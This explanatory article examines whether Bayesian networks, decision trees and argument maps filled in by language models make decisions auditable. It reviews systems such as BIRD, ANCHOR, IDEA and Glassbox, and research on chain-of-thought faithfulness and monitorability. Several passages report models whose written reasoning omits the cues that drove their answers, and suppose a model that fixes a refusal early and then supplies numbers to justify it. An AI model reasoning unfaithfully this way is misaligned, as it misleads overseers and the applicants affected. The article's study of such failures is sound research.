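# Do Bayesian networks, decision trees and argument maps make language-model decisions auditable?

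## What a probabilistic scaffold is and what it promises an overseer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help people make decisions in medicine, law and public administration. A model can process a benefit applicant's file and, within seconds, generate an answer that the applicant qualifies, with a fluent paragraph of reasons. But the official who has to sign the decision cannot learn why this applicant qualifies and the last one did not by inspecting the billions of numerical parameters that produced the answer.

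A scaffold is an explicit structure, such as a Bayesian network, a decision tree, an argument map or a plain checklist, that the model fills in. Anything the model writes into it is an entry, whether a variable, a link, a probability, a score or a "yes" for this applicant. A fixed procedure, the combination rule, then turns the entries into a decision. Designers hope that an overseer can read the entries, dispute one that looks wrong and thereby change the decision in a predictable direction. Lawyers and computer scientists call this property contestability.

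### One application in three structures

Suppose the law grants a benefit to people who are out of work, have no regular income and have paid contributions for at least a year. An applicant's file holds a dismissal letter, bank statements and a contribution record with gaps.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables whose arrows show direct probabilistic dependence. Each variable comes with a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the variables that point to it. For the benefit, arrows run from all three factors to eligibility, and another runs from employment to income, because people who lose a job usually lose their pay. Say the model reads the file and puts the probability that the applicant is out of work at 0.9. It puts the probability of having no regular income at 0.8 for someone out of work and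 0.05 for someone in work, and the probability of sufficient contributions at 0.9. The statute itself settles the table for eligibility: probability 1 when all three conditions hold, 0 in the other seven combinations. So

P(eligible) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648.

An official who trusts the contribution record less can change the last 0.9 to 0.5, which lowers the result to 0.36. Evidence can also change probabilities earlier in the network. If a payslip proves that the applicant has a regular income, the probability of eligibility falls to zero, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lowers the probability that the applicant is out of work from 0.9 to about 0.65.

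A decision tree is a branching sequence of questions that ends in decisions. The top question here is whether the applicant is out of work. "No" leads to refusal, "yes" leads to a question about income and then one about contributions, and three favorable answers lead to a grant. The model supplies the answers for this case, and the combination rule is to follow the path. Decision analysts also use a richer version in which branches carry probabilities and end points carry values. Suppose refusing an eligible applicant does twice as much harm as paying an ineligible one. If the probability of eligibility is 0.648, the expected harm of refusing is 2 × 0.648, or about 1.30, and the expected harm of paying is about 0.35, so the rule is to pay.

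An argument map is a graph of claims that support or attack one another. Here the root claim is that the applicant qualifies. The dismissal letter supports it. The bank statements attack it because they show the same sum arriving every month. A further claim, that a friend is repaying a loan, weakens that attack. Each claim has a base score, its strength before counting its supporters and attackers. A formula uses these scores to calculate the root claim's strength, starting from the outermost claims. An official who doubts the loan explanation can lower its base score, which strengthens the bank statements' attack and weakens the root claim.

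### The steps, and who takes them

However different they look, all such systems go through the same five steps:

1. Choose the variables or claims and the links between them.
2. Supply the numbers, such as conditional probabilities, base scores or the values of outcomes.
3. Assign the values for the case at hand, for example that this applicant is out of work.
4. Apply the combination rule.
5. Give the result, with the structure behind it, to a reviewer.

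People, ordinary software and the language model can divide these steps in many ways, and the division matters more for an audit than the shape of the graph. In some systems, experts draw the graph and the model only reads the file. In others, such as *BIRD* (2024), the model also helps build the Bayesian network, with variables in everyday language. The numbers in such systems are often elicited probabilities, which designers get by asking a person or a model rather than estimating them from data.

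Systems differ most at the fourth step. Some use external execution, in which the model fills in the scaffold and ordinary software multiplies the probabilities or follows the branches. In others, the model writes the structure and then the answer in the same stretch of text. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) includes both arrangements. One of its tasks is to grade a student's chemistry answer against a rubric of six to eight weighted true-or-false items. In the basic arrangement, the model marks the items and then states the total. In the alternative, it passes its marks to a small program that calculates the total.

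A model that states its own total may add the scores incorrectly. It may also reach the grade by a shortcut from the student's answer, so that the rubric agrees with the grade but did not affect it. Agreement between a model's answer and what its scaffold implies is called self-consistency, and as Somov and colleagues point out, it does not show that the answer depends on the scaffold. To show that, researchers need an edit test, in which they change an entry in the scaffold, hold the input fixed and check whether the model's answer changes as the combination rule requires.

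### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. Researchers had often conflated the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. In the paper's example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge will rely on it.

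Some of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings apply directly to scaffolds. Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging its quality, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A designer's statement that a method is "inherently interpretable" also remains a claim until someone tests it. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, and they propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough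 for a particular model and task. No agreed measure of this has emerged since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models.

The explanation most people see is the chain of thought, the free-form reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether this reasoning reflects the model's computation, as many researchers had at first assumed. They planted cues in the input and checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text that suggested a particular answer shifted the models' outputs significantly, but the written reasoning did not mention it.

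In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's answers depended on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. They collected 100 samples of reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. They then cut each sample short after every sentence and asked the model to answer from what remained. On three sets of school-level science questions, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. When they inserted a mistake into the reasoning instead, the tasks ranked in much the same order.

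The contrast probably arises because models rely on their written steps when they can't answer correctly without them. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without written reasoning, while on the algebra, written reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. This explanation would also fit another of Lanham and colleagues' findings, that larger and more capable models reasoned less faithfully on most tasks. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), published the same month, gave early evidence in favor of structure. When the researchers had models split a question into sub-questions and then corrupted the resulting text, the final answer changed much more often than it did with corrupted free-form reasoning.

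Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the concern to newer systems. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) report that unfaithful reasoning persists in the most advanced public models. They report an improving trend in the AI company Anthropic's own evaluations and some signs of a decline in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The case for putting a structure in between

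One response to unreliable free-form explanations is to move the decision out of the language model instead of explaining it. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues for this under the name Glassbox. The paper criticizes the common practice of running a separate procedure after a decision to estimate which parts of the input mattered to an opaque model. Such estimates can change drastically when the input barely changes. They also give an applicant nothing to appeal against, because disputing the estimate is not disputing the model. An older remedy was to use a simple, readable model from the start. Leonelli thinks that option is no longer available in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." The applicant's letters and bank statements still have to be read, which a decision tree cannot do.

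The Glassbox design uses a language model to read the file and a Bayesian network to reason about its contents. Domain experts, legal authorities or auditors specify the network in advance, including its variables, arrows and prior probabilities. The language model proposes a value for each variable. The network checks whether these values are consistent with each other, computes the probability of the outcome and outputs a record of the calculation, which a language model then puts into ordinary prose.

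Leonelli's worked case is also a benefit application, with four conditions: employment, income, residency and contributions. The language model extracts "unemployed" with high confidence, along with a weak signal of regular income. The network flags the mismatch, and the system has the language model re-examine only the income evidence, such as bank statements and freelance contracts. On the second pass, the model finds that the applicant has no regular income. The final trace gives probabilities of 0.91 for unemployment, 0.97 for residency, 0.88 for the contribution record, 0.83 for the absence of income and 0.87 for eligibility. An applicant who is refused can contest the evidence for a single line, such as the contribution record.

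In these illustrative figures, the probability of eligibility (0.87) is higher than that of the least probable condition (0.83). That would be impossible if the law required all four conditions, so the network must give some chance of eligibility to people who fail at least one. The experts may have intended this, or their conditional probability table may contain an error. The trace lists the nodes but omits that table, so an auditor would need both to tell which.

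To guard against misreading, the design also calls for the language model's findings to enter the network as likelihood ratios rather than established facts. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the condition holds than if it does not. Suppose the prior probability that an applicant is out of work is 0.6, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A reading of the file with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.86, and the network's other variables can still lower that figure. Nobody yet has a principled way to get such ratios from a language model, as Leonelli acknowledges, and the Glassbox system is still a research proposal that nobody has built.

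A more ambitious version of the idea comes from research on the safety of very capable AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose what they call a Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and answers questions about it without pursuing goals in it. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could account for the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories:

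P(answer | question) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory),

where the sum runs over all the theories. The averaging serves caution. Imagine two theories that fit the data equally well, one giving a proposed action a 40% chance of serious harm and the other giving it none. The average is 20%, and a guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would stop the action. A system that had settled on the harmless theory would let it through.

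*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the later statement of the plan, is closer to a scaffold as defined here. A neural network, the Predictor, can give a probability directly. Alternatively, a second component, the Explainer, can propose a few relevant statements in plain language, the Predictor can assign probabilities to them, and the system can average over them to get the answer. The system can then return the statements with the answer as a trace of the explanation. Here the machine takes the first two steps, which Glassbox leaves to experts and institutions. To keep the result honest, the training objective penalizes probabilities that contradict one another. A rationale that sounds good but does not support its conclusion should therefore make the Predictor less accurate, and training should remove it.

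### A readable structure on top of opaque judgments

Both proposals make the calculation visible but don't fully expose the judgments that go into it. In the benefit example, anyone can check that 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.648, but the 0.9 for contributions came from the same billions of parameters as the bare "yes" that the scaffold was supposed to improve on. Suppose something irrelevant in the file, perhaps the applicant's surname, led the model to write 0.5 instead. The arithmetic would still be correct, the result would be 0.36, and the entry would still be labelled "sufficient contributions". Researchers use the term leakage when an entry carries information about the answer beyond what its label describes.

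Proponents acknowledge many of these problems. Leonelli describes how a language model might systematically miss the phrases that signal a condition, so that the condition comes out as more probable where the text gives no sign of it. Nothing in the network's structure would reveal the fault. The paper also warns that institutions may give orderly traces more authority than a bare answer, which makes a mistake in the network more serious. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the inference machine's intuitive and often more precise answers would generally remain uninterpretable, much as a physicist cannot put into words every quick judgment about how water will flow. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that getting a model to report what it internally represents is a problem "not fully resolved", since the Predictor could hold beliefs that never appear as statements. There are signs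 of such a gap in today's models, which have not had the proposed training. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found that only two of seven models gave direct probabilities within about two percentage points, on average, of what their separately stated components implied.

The promise of an auditable decision contains two claims. The first is that the answer follows from the structure. External execution comes close to guaranteeing this, and an auditor can check it by running the combination rule again. The second is that the structure reports how the model reached its judgments, meaning that its entries are faithful. Checking this takes experiments on the model, because recalculation can't detect an unfaithful entry. Either claim can fail while the other holds. A model may fill in a rubric faithfully and then add up the scores incorrectly. It may also settle on refusal at the first page of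 the file and then supply numbers that multiply out to a refusal, in which case the official would find no error in any step.

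## Building a Bayesian network with a language model and computing its answer

In the benefit example, a statute settled which conditions mattered and how they combined, but most decisions have no such statute. A government placing charging stations for electric cars, for example, must work out what makes a site suitable before anyone can put probabilities on it. *BIRD*, a system by Yu Feng and three colleagues, uses a language model for that work and ordinary software for the final calculation. Several later systems build on it.

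### From a question to a probability in six steps

BIRD takes a general scenario, such as the planning of charging stations, and two opposed outcomes, such as building at a site or not. It also takes a sentence or so about the case, for example that the site is on a busy highway with no charging stations nearby. It then goes through six steps:

1. Generate factors. The model sees the scenario and the outcomes but not the case. For each outcome, it writes ten sentences about situations that would make the outcome more likely, then condenses them into factors with a few possible values each. One factor might be the type of road, with "major travel route" and "local street" as its values.
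2. Filter the factors. The model states which outcome each value supports, and the software drops factors that make no difference, such as the color of the vehicles.
3. Collect rough ratings. The software draws 128 random combinations, each with one value for every factor. The model rates each combination on a seven-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the software converts to 0, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 or 100%.
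4. Fit the numbers. Each factor value gets a single probability, which starts at 75%, 50% or 25% depending on the outcome it supports. The software adjusts these probabilities until a formula that combines them comes close to the model's ratings. A penalty discourages any value from switching sides.
5. Match the case. The model now reads about the case and picks the factor values that the text implies. It does this three times, the majority wins, and a further check removes values that don't follow from the text.
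6. Calculate. The software treats the matched values as certain. Where the text doesn't settle a factor, it treats all of that factor's values as equally likely and averages the outcome's probability over them.

The designers kept the case out of the first four steps so that the factors would be neutral. If the prompt described a wealthy neighborhood, the model might infer that charging stations are usually built in such places and omit more general factors such as accessibility.

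The resulting Bayesian network is very simple, with every factor linked to the outcome and no factor linked to another. A user can overwrite any fitted probability, which updates the answer. But these probabilities only summarize the model's ratings of imaginary cases. BIRD never collects the model's own answer to the real case, so the network replaces the model's direct judgment and does not explain it.

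### The pooling formula

Eleven factors with two values each have 2,048 possible combinations, and a full conditional probability table would need a row for every one. BIRD gets by with 22 numbers, one per factor value, because it calculates each row from them. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities attached to the values in a combination, then

P(outcome | all factors) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)].

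The formula comes from a 1982 paper by Robert Bordley on combining several probability assessments. Bordley's version allows a different weight for each source and any starting probability for the outcome. BIRD gives every factor a weight of 1 and starts from 50%.

Suppose a site is on a major route (0.8), has no other chargers nearby (0.7) and has no shops or restaurants (0.4). The formula gives

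(0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.224 / 0.260, or about 0.86.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The three probabilities become 4 to 1, 7 to 3 and 2 to 3, which multiply to about 6.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. If the text doesn't mention shops or restaurants, and having them would count as 0.6, the software averages the answer without them (0.86) and the answer with them (0.93) and reports about 0.90. It weights the two possibilities equally, even though a busy highway probably has a restaurant somewhere along it.

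The 50% starting point can also distort the answer. If only one site in ten gets a station, and each of two features on its own raises the chance to 50%, then both features are strong evidence for building. Bordley's general formula would combine them into a 90% chance, but BIRD's version treats them as neutral and stays at 50%.

Multiplying odds is correct only if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the outcome, learning one factor's value doesn't change the probability of another's. Suppose the model lists both "major travel route" and "serves long-distance drivers", which for this site are the same fact. The software multiplies by 4 a second time, raising the odds to about 25 to 1 and the probability from 0.86 to 0.96. The apparent risk of a mistake falls from 14% to 4%, although nobody has learned anything new about the site.

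### Overlapping and missing factors

This happens in practice. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven factors that BIRD generated for the question of whether noodles cook more efficiently in hot or warm water. They include both "Noodle Hydration Process" and "Hydration Process", both "Energy Efficiency" and "Energy Consumption", and three factors about cooking time. Some of the factors' values nearly restate the conclusion, for example that hot water significantly reduces cooking time.

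When the researchers entered the condition that noodles spend less time in hot water, the system matched it to six factor values, three of which state that cooking is faster. At BIRD's starting value of 0.75 each, those three alone would give odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of about 0.96. Because all three state the same fact, they should count once, which would give 0.75.

Step 4 can correct some of this. If the model rates combinations containing both copies of a fact no higher than the fact alone warrants, the software will lower both numbers. For example, two factors at 0.67 give the same odds as one at 0.8. But a case that matches only one of the two copies then gets too little weight. An auditor who finds a low number on an important factor can't tell whether the model rated the factor as minor or the software split its weight with a near-duplicate further down the list.

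A careful reader can spot duplicate factors, but missing ones are harder to notice, and BIRD's calculation assumes that there are none. The noodle list has no factors for altitude, food safety or the quantity of noodles, so BIRD could not match three conditions on these subjects to any factor and returned "unknown".

A partial match may be worse, because the system then gives a confident answer that ignores part of what the text said. *BIRD* analyzes cases that its system got wrong and ordinary step-by-step reasoning got right, and attributes 57% of the errors to factors that did not cover everything in the condition. Another 30% came from matching the case to the wrong values, and only 13% came from the final probability. Most of the errors therefore arose before the arithmetic, which is the step that external execution protects.

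### How BIRD compares with asking the model directly

The main test used pairs of conditions that favor the same outcome. Crowd workers judged which condition favored it more strongly, or whether the two were equal. Five workers labelled each pair, two more joined when agreement was low, and the researchers kept 350 of 450 pairs. They asked for comparisons because seven annotators in a pilot study had failed to agree on absolute probabilities. Each system then gave a probability for each condition without seeing the other, and the researchers checked whether the two probabilities were in the order the workers had chosen.

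BIRD scored an F1 of 0.59 with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and random guessing would score 0.33. GPT-4 with chain of thought scored 0.29. When GPT-4 was given both conditions at once and only had to pick the stronger, it scored 0.54, so it could usually distinguish them.

GPT-4 probably scores low on separate conditions because it often gives the same round number twice, which is wrong for the 88% of pairs that people did not judge equal. BIRD's formula multiplies several fitted numbers, so it rarely produces ties. Its advantage over GPT-4 may therefore come partly from finer-grained numbers and only partly from better judgment.

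The fitting step contributed little. With Llama 3.1, a later Meta model, BIRD scored 0.59 with fitted probabilities and 0.57 with the unadjusted starting values of 75%, 50% and 25%. Most of the gain came from breaking the question into factors and noting which outcome each one favors. An auditor could check those entries without judging the exact probabilities.

BIRD and chain of thought scored similarly when the system only had to pick the more likely outcome. Llama 3.1 did slightly better with BIRD on all three datasets (74.3% against 72.6% on questions about the order of events, 73.0% against 71.5% on planning, and 92.3% against 90.8% on common sense). Llama 2 did better with BIRD on the first dataset and worse on the other two.

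These figures leave out every case that BIRD could not match to a factor. With Llama 3.1, that was 34% of the cases about the order of events, 19% of those about planning and 27% of those about common sense. With Llama 2, it was 54% of the cases about the order of events. The researchers point out that they removed these cases without looking at the correct answers, that both methods faced the same remaining cases, and that a user could fall back on chain of thought for the rest. The comparison of accuracy is fair, but the fallback would leave an overseer with no structure to inspect for a fifth to a half of the decisions. The cases were also far simpler than a real file. Two of the three datasets consist largely of conditions written by GPT-4, and the average condition in all three is about 80 characters long.

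*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to BIRD, estimates what percentages the model's verbal ratings stand for instead of fixing them in advance. It also adds terms for pairs of factors whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. To fill in unknown factors, it has the model propose 50 plausible completions of the case, so that related factors vary together, as a high income and a stable job tend to. Across five datasets, IDEA scored 78.6% with the open model Qwen-3-32B, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77.9% by answering directly. For users with access to a strong model, the main reason to use such a network is that they can inspect and edit it.

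IDEA also makes edits precise. In its loan example, setting the weight of credit history to zero removes that factor from the calculation and raises the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore credit history doesn't guarantee that it will. But even after the edit, the model still reads the applicant's credit history when it proposes values for the unknown factors. A poor record could lead it to guess that the applicant's job is unstable, and the edit wouldn't remove that effect.

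### ANCHOR's longer list of factors

To reduce "unknown" results, ANCHOR generates many more factors than BIRD, which yields perhaps a dozen for most scenarios. ANCHOR has the model write batches of ten sentences for or against the outcomes and extract factors from each batch, stopping after 20 rounds or once it has about 80 factors. Ordinary software then clusters factors with similar meanings, and the model names each cluster and removes redundant entries.

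Factors are short standalone statements such as "reduced cooking time". To match them to a case, the software retrieves the five closest factors from each of the three closest clusters. The model votes three times on which of these apply and then reviews the selection. Any factor that doesn't apply is left out of the calculation.

A longer list of factors makes double counting more likely, so Qiu and colleagues added latent variables, which are broad concepts that nobody observes directly. In the noodle example, the model sorts the factors under five latent variables, including texture, flavor and efficiency. The outcome influences each latent variable, which in turn influences the factors under it. Evidence from related factors then passes through a single variable, which limits the effect of double counting.

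Suppose a latent variable is "on" with probability 0.9 under one outcome and 0.1 under the other, and that all factors under it have a value of 0.8. One such factor gives the first outcome a probability of 0.74. A second copy of the factor raises it to 0.85, and further copies can't raise it above 0.90. With plain multiplication, one copy would give 0.80, two would give 0.94, and many would give almost 1. ANCHOR calculates the answer both ways and reports a weighted average, so it reduces overcounting but doesn't eliminate it.

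The researchers tested ANCHOR on the common-sense pairs, which they had expanded from 350 to 530. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, ANCHOR matched 99.95% of conditions to at least one factor and scored an F1 of 0.61. With the same model, BIRD matched 87.8% and scored 0.42, or 0.53 when the researchers forced it to match every condition. ANCHOR also used about a quarter as many tokens as BIRD, mostly because it narrows down the candidate factors before calling the language model.

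Clustering the factors and including latent variables both seem to improve ANCHOR's answers. In a separate set of runs with the same model, its F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.40 when it kept the long list of factors without clustering them, and to 0.51 when it left out the latent variables.

Matching nearly every case risks incorrect matches, which the coverage figure doesn't show. BIRD's instructions to the model are to be strict and accept a value only when the text directly implies it. ANCHOR's instructions for the same task are to be "inclusive rather than restrictive". Given only that someone is cooking a large quantity of noodles, ANCHOR activated nine factors, including both "starch breakdown inefficiency" and "effective breakdown of starches". BIRD's "unknown" was arguably the better answer, since it would have shown an overseer that the structure couldn't help with that case. Qiu and colleagues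 acknowledge the danger of replacing abstentions with confident but incorrect matches, and they recommend human oversight and regular audits of the matched factors.

Misleading labels would soon hinder an audit of that kind. In the published noodle network, the factor about foodborne illness is under the latent variable for flavor, while the latent variable for safety contains four factors about water temperature and heat. A reviewer who relied on the names to give food safety more weight would adjust the wrong part of the network.

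The paper is also inconsistent about which way the arrows run. They go from the outcome to the latent variables in the equations, but from the latent variables to the outcome in the pseudocode. With two latent variables like the one above, and one factor of 0.8 under each, the equations give 0.89 and the pseudocode gives 0.79. Anyone who wanted to recalculate an ANCHOR decision would need the program itself.

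### What an auditor would misread in the table

When an arrow runs from an outcome to a factor, the factor's table should contain P(factor | outcome), which is how often the factor occurs among cases with that outcome. ANCHOR instead prompts the model for P(outcome | factor), the probability of the outcome given the factor, and enters the answer in the table as if it were P(factor | outcome). For the opposite outcome, it enters 1 minus that number.

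The two probabilities can be very different. Suppose residents petition for a charging station at 9 of every 1,000 sites that end up getting one, and at 1 of every 1,000 that don't. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, a site with a petition has a 90% chance of getting a station. ANCHOR's table would contain 0.9 and 0.1, while the true frequencies are 0.009 and 0.001. The plain multiplication still gives the right answer because it uses only the ratio between the two entries, which is 9 to 1 either way. Qiu and colleagues justify the substitution this way, but they state that it requires a symmetry assumption and warn that a few badly estimated factors with large weights can dominate the answer.

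An auditor who read the table literally and compared the 0.9 with past records would conclude that it was a hundred times too high. If the auditor corrected it to 0.009, the software would set the other entry to 0.991, and the petition would become overwhelming evidence against building. A well-informed correction would then push the decision in the wrong direction, which defeats the purpose of making it contestable. Presenting each number as a ratio of evidence for and against would avoid this without changing the arithmetic.

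With latent variables, even the ratio no longer measures what the model was asked to estimate. The model estimates how strongly a factor supports the outcome, but ANCHOR uses that number for the link between the factor and the latent variable. As a result, the network in the example above gives only 0.74 for a factor that the model put at 0.8.

BIRD has a milder version of the same problem. Its software fits all the numbers jointly, so a fitted 0.8 is a weight in the formula and may not be the probability of the outcome when only that factor is known. If the one other factor has values of 0.7 and 0.3 and the case doesn't mention it, BIRD's answer is about 0.77 rather than 0.8. A reviewer can still raise or lower such a number knowing that the answer will move in the same direction. Neither the BIRD test nor the ANCHOR test measured whether any of these numbers match observed frequencies.

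### Choosing the links

In a fuller network, variables also influence one another, as employment influenced income in the benefit example, and somebody has to decide which arrows to draw between them. Statistical programs need many records to estimate the arrows, and experts are slow and expensive. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can choose the arrows with little or no data.

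The first method, PromptBN, uses a single prompt. The model receives each variable's name, description and possible values, and returns the whole graph with a short justification for each arrow. It has to write the graph twice, once as a list of parents for each variable and once as a list of arrows.

Software then checks that the two versions agree and that the graph has no cycles, meaning that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. A Bayesian network can't contain a cycle, because its tables define a consistent set of probabilities only if the calculation can start from variables without parents and work forward. If either check fails, the software prompts the model again, up to a fixed number of attempts. A graph that passes both checks is usable but not necessarily correct, since it would also pass if the model had pointed every arrow the wrong way.

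The second method, ReActBN, improves on that graph when some data are available. Software lists every arrow that could be added, removed or reversed without creating a cycle, and scores each resulting graph with the Bayesian information criterion:

score = log-likelihood of the data − (number of parameters / 2) × log(number of records).

The first term of the score rewards graphs that fit the data, and the second penalizes complexity. A conventional program would always make the change to the graph with the best score. ReActBN instead shows the language model the ten best-scoring changes, and the model picks one or stops. This repeats for up to 20 rounds.

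Zhang and colleagues compared the results with published networks. They counted the arrows they would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the model's graph into the published one, ignoring differences in direction that no amount of data could settle. The table gives average errors over five runs, with 100 records for ReActBN.

| Network | Variables | Links in published network | PromptBN errors | ReActBN errors |
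|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| Blockchain | 12 | 13 | 15.2 | 11.0 |
| Covid | 15 | 34 | 45.0 | 32.8 |
| Child | 20 | 25 | 21.6 | 18.0 |
| Insurance | 27 | 52 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| Disputed3 | 27 | 34 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| Hailfinder | 56 | 66 | 76.8 | 75.0 |

PromptBN did well on the two smallest networks and often beat earlier methods that also used a language model without data. But it made more errors than a graph with no links on Blockchain, Covid and Hailfinder, and only slightly fewer on Child and Alarm. A graph with no links has one error for each link in the published network. Adding data improved the graphs for most networks, though 100 records made the one for Asia worse. With 250 records, Zhang and colleagues reduced the errors on Asia to 1.

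Results on the small networks may also overstate what the models can work out. Asia and Cancer are standard test cases that the models could have seen in training. To check for memorization, Zhang and colleagues gave the model only the variables' names, without descriptions. Errors on Hailfinder rose from 77 to 119, which they take as evidence that the model reasons from the descriptions. But the model still reproduced the Asia graph perfectly from eight abbreviated names, which is consistent with memorization. The three newest networks are a better guide to unfamiliar problems, and PromptBN beat a blank graph on only one of them.

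The choice of model made a large and unpredictable difference. On Alarm, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made 14 errors, OpenAI's older GPT-4o made 32, and OpenAI's o3-pro, a stronger reasoner on most tests, made 45. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may draw better graphs.

The tests also measured only the graphs, not the decisions that would follow from them, and some wrong arrows would hardly change an answer. Missing arrows are the bigger worry for an auditor. Each arrow the model draws comes with a sentence such as "Bronchitis can cause dyspnoea", which a doctor can accept or dispute. A missing arrow means that two variables have no direct connection, but the model doesn't write this down for a doctor to check.

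### Fixing the structure before or after seeing the case

Designers of all these systems have to decide when the structure becomes final. In *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026), people choose the variables, their possible values and the links before the model contributes anything. The model then simulates a panel of respondents who estimate each probability in the tables, and software discards the extreme answers and averages the rest. The demonstration uses eight variables from social psychology to study why people with diabetes might consult an Ayurvedic doctor. Other systems take the structure from a written policy. In BIRD, the model chooses the factors before it receives the case.

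Other designs let the case affect the structure. In the design by He and colleagues, the model checks whether its factors cover everything relevant in the case and adds more if they don't. ANCHOR lists its factors in advance, but according to its pseudocode, the model creates the latent variables after matching the case to those factors, using only the ones that apply.

Many of BIRD's errors came from missing factors, and a structure that adapts to the case will miss fewer. But a fixed structure is easier to oversee. Experts can review it once, before it affects anyone, and testers can run hundreds of old cases through it. Officials can also compare two applicants line by line, because the system judged both on the same factors. If the model builds a new structure for each applicant, two decisions may differ because of the facts or because the model chose to consider different factors.

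A model that settles on a conclusion while reading the file could choose factors, as well as numbers, to support it. BIRD's order of steps prevents it from choosing factors this way, but the model could still bias the matching in step 5.

For decisions about people's rights or money, a fixed structure seems the better default, provided the system reports what it could not match. An official can then decide a case by hand if the file mentions something outside the list. If the same thing keeps coming up, the institution can add it as a factor for everyone. BIRD's design allows this because its software can recalculate only the parts that a new factor affects.

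## How accurate the probabilities supplied by language models are

After experts choose a Bayesian network's variables and arrows, someone still has to fill in its probability tables. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can do this. The researchers hid the probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks and had the models supply them.

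### Eighty networks with known tables

The networks come from a public collection covering medicine, engineering, law and other fields, and each has between 5 and 50 variables. Nafar and colleagues kept the published structures, so the models did not have to choose variables or arrows. The researchers described the variables and then asked for each row of a probability table in one of two ways. The model either gave a number for each possible value in a separate query, after which software divided the numbers by their sum, or gave the whole row at once.

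To score the results, they used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far estimated probabilities are from the true ones and is zero when they agree:

divergence = Σ true probability × log₂(true probability / estimated probability).

If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, an estimate of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.17, and a uniform guess of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.53. The measure penalizes overconfidence heavily. If the true probability is 0.7, an estimate of 0.99 scores 1.12, far worse than the 0.12 for a uniform guess, even though 0.99 is on the correct side of 0.5. The score for a whole network weights each row by how often its combination of parent values occurs.

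When GPT-4o estimated each value separately, its median divergence was lower than that of uniform tables, and random numbers did worst. Tables counted from sampled cases needed about 30 cases to match it. That is a modest standard, since a variable with five two-valued parents has 32 rows, so 30 cases would leave some rows empty. Asking for whole rows gave less accurate and more variable results. When the researchers swapped the variables' names or left out the descriptions, the models did little better than random numbers, so their answers depended on what the question was about. Having the models reason in writing first made no difference.

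The worst method used the probability the model assigned to each possible value as its next word, instead of a number the model wrote. It did worse than random numbers, though the scoring may exaggerate the failure. If a value wasn't among the 20 most likely words, which happened in 12% of cases, the researchers gave it a probability of zero, which the scoring software replaced with 0.00000001. A value with a true probability of 10% then adds more than 2 to the divergence.

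### Differences between rows, models and fields

In the 2026 journal version, Nafar and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models may well do better.

The journal version also scores the tables by weighting every row equally. On this measure, most models did worse than uniform guesses when they supplied whole rows. Their estimates were apparently better for common situations than for rare ones. An auditor who reads a table row by row would therefore find many rows that are less accurate than the network's overall score suggests.

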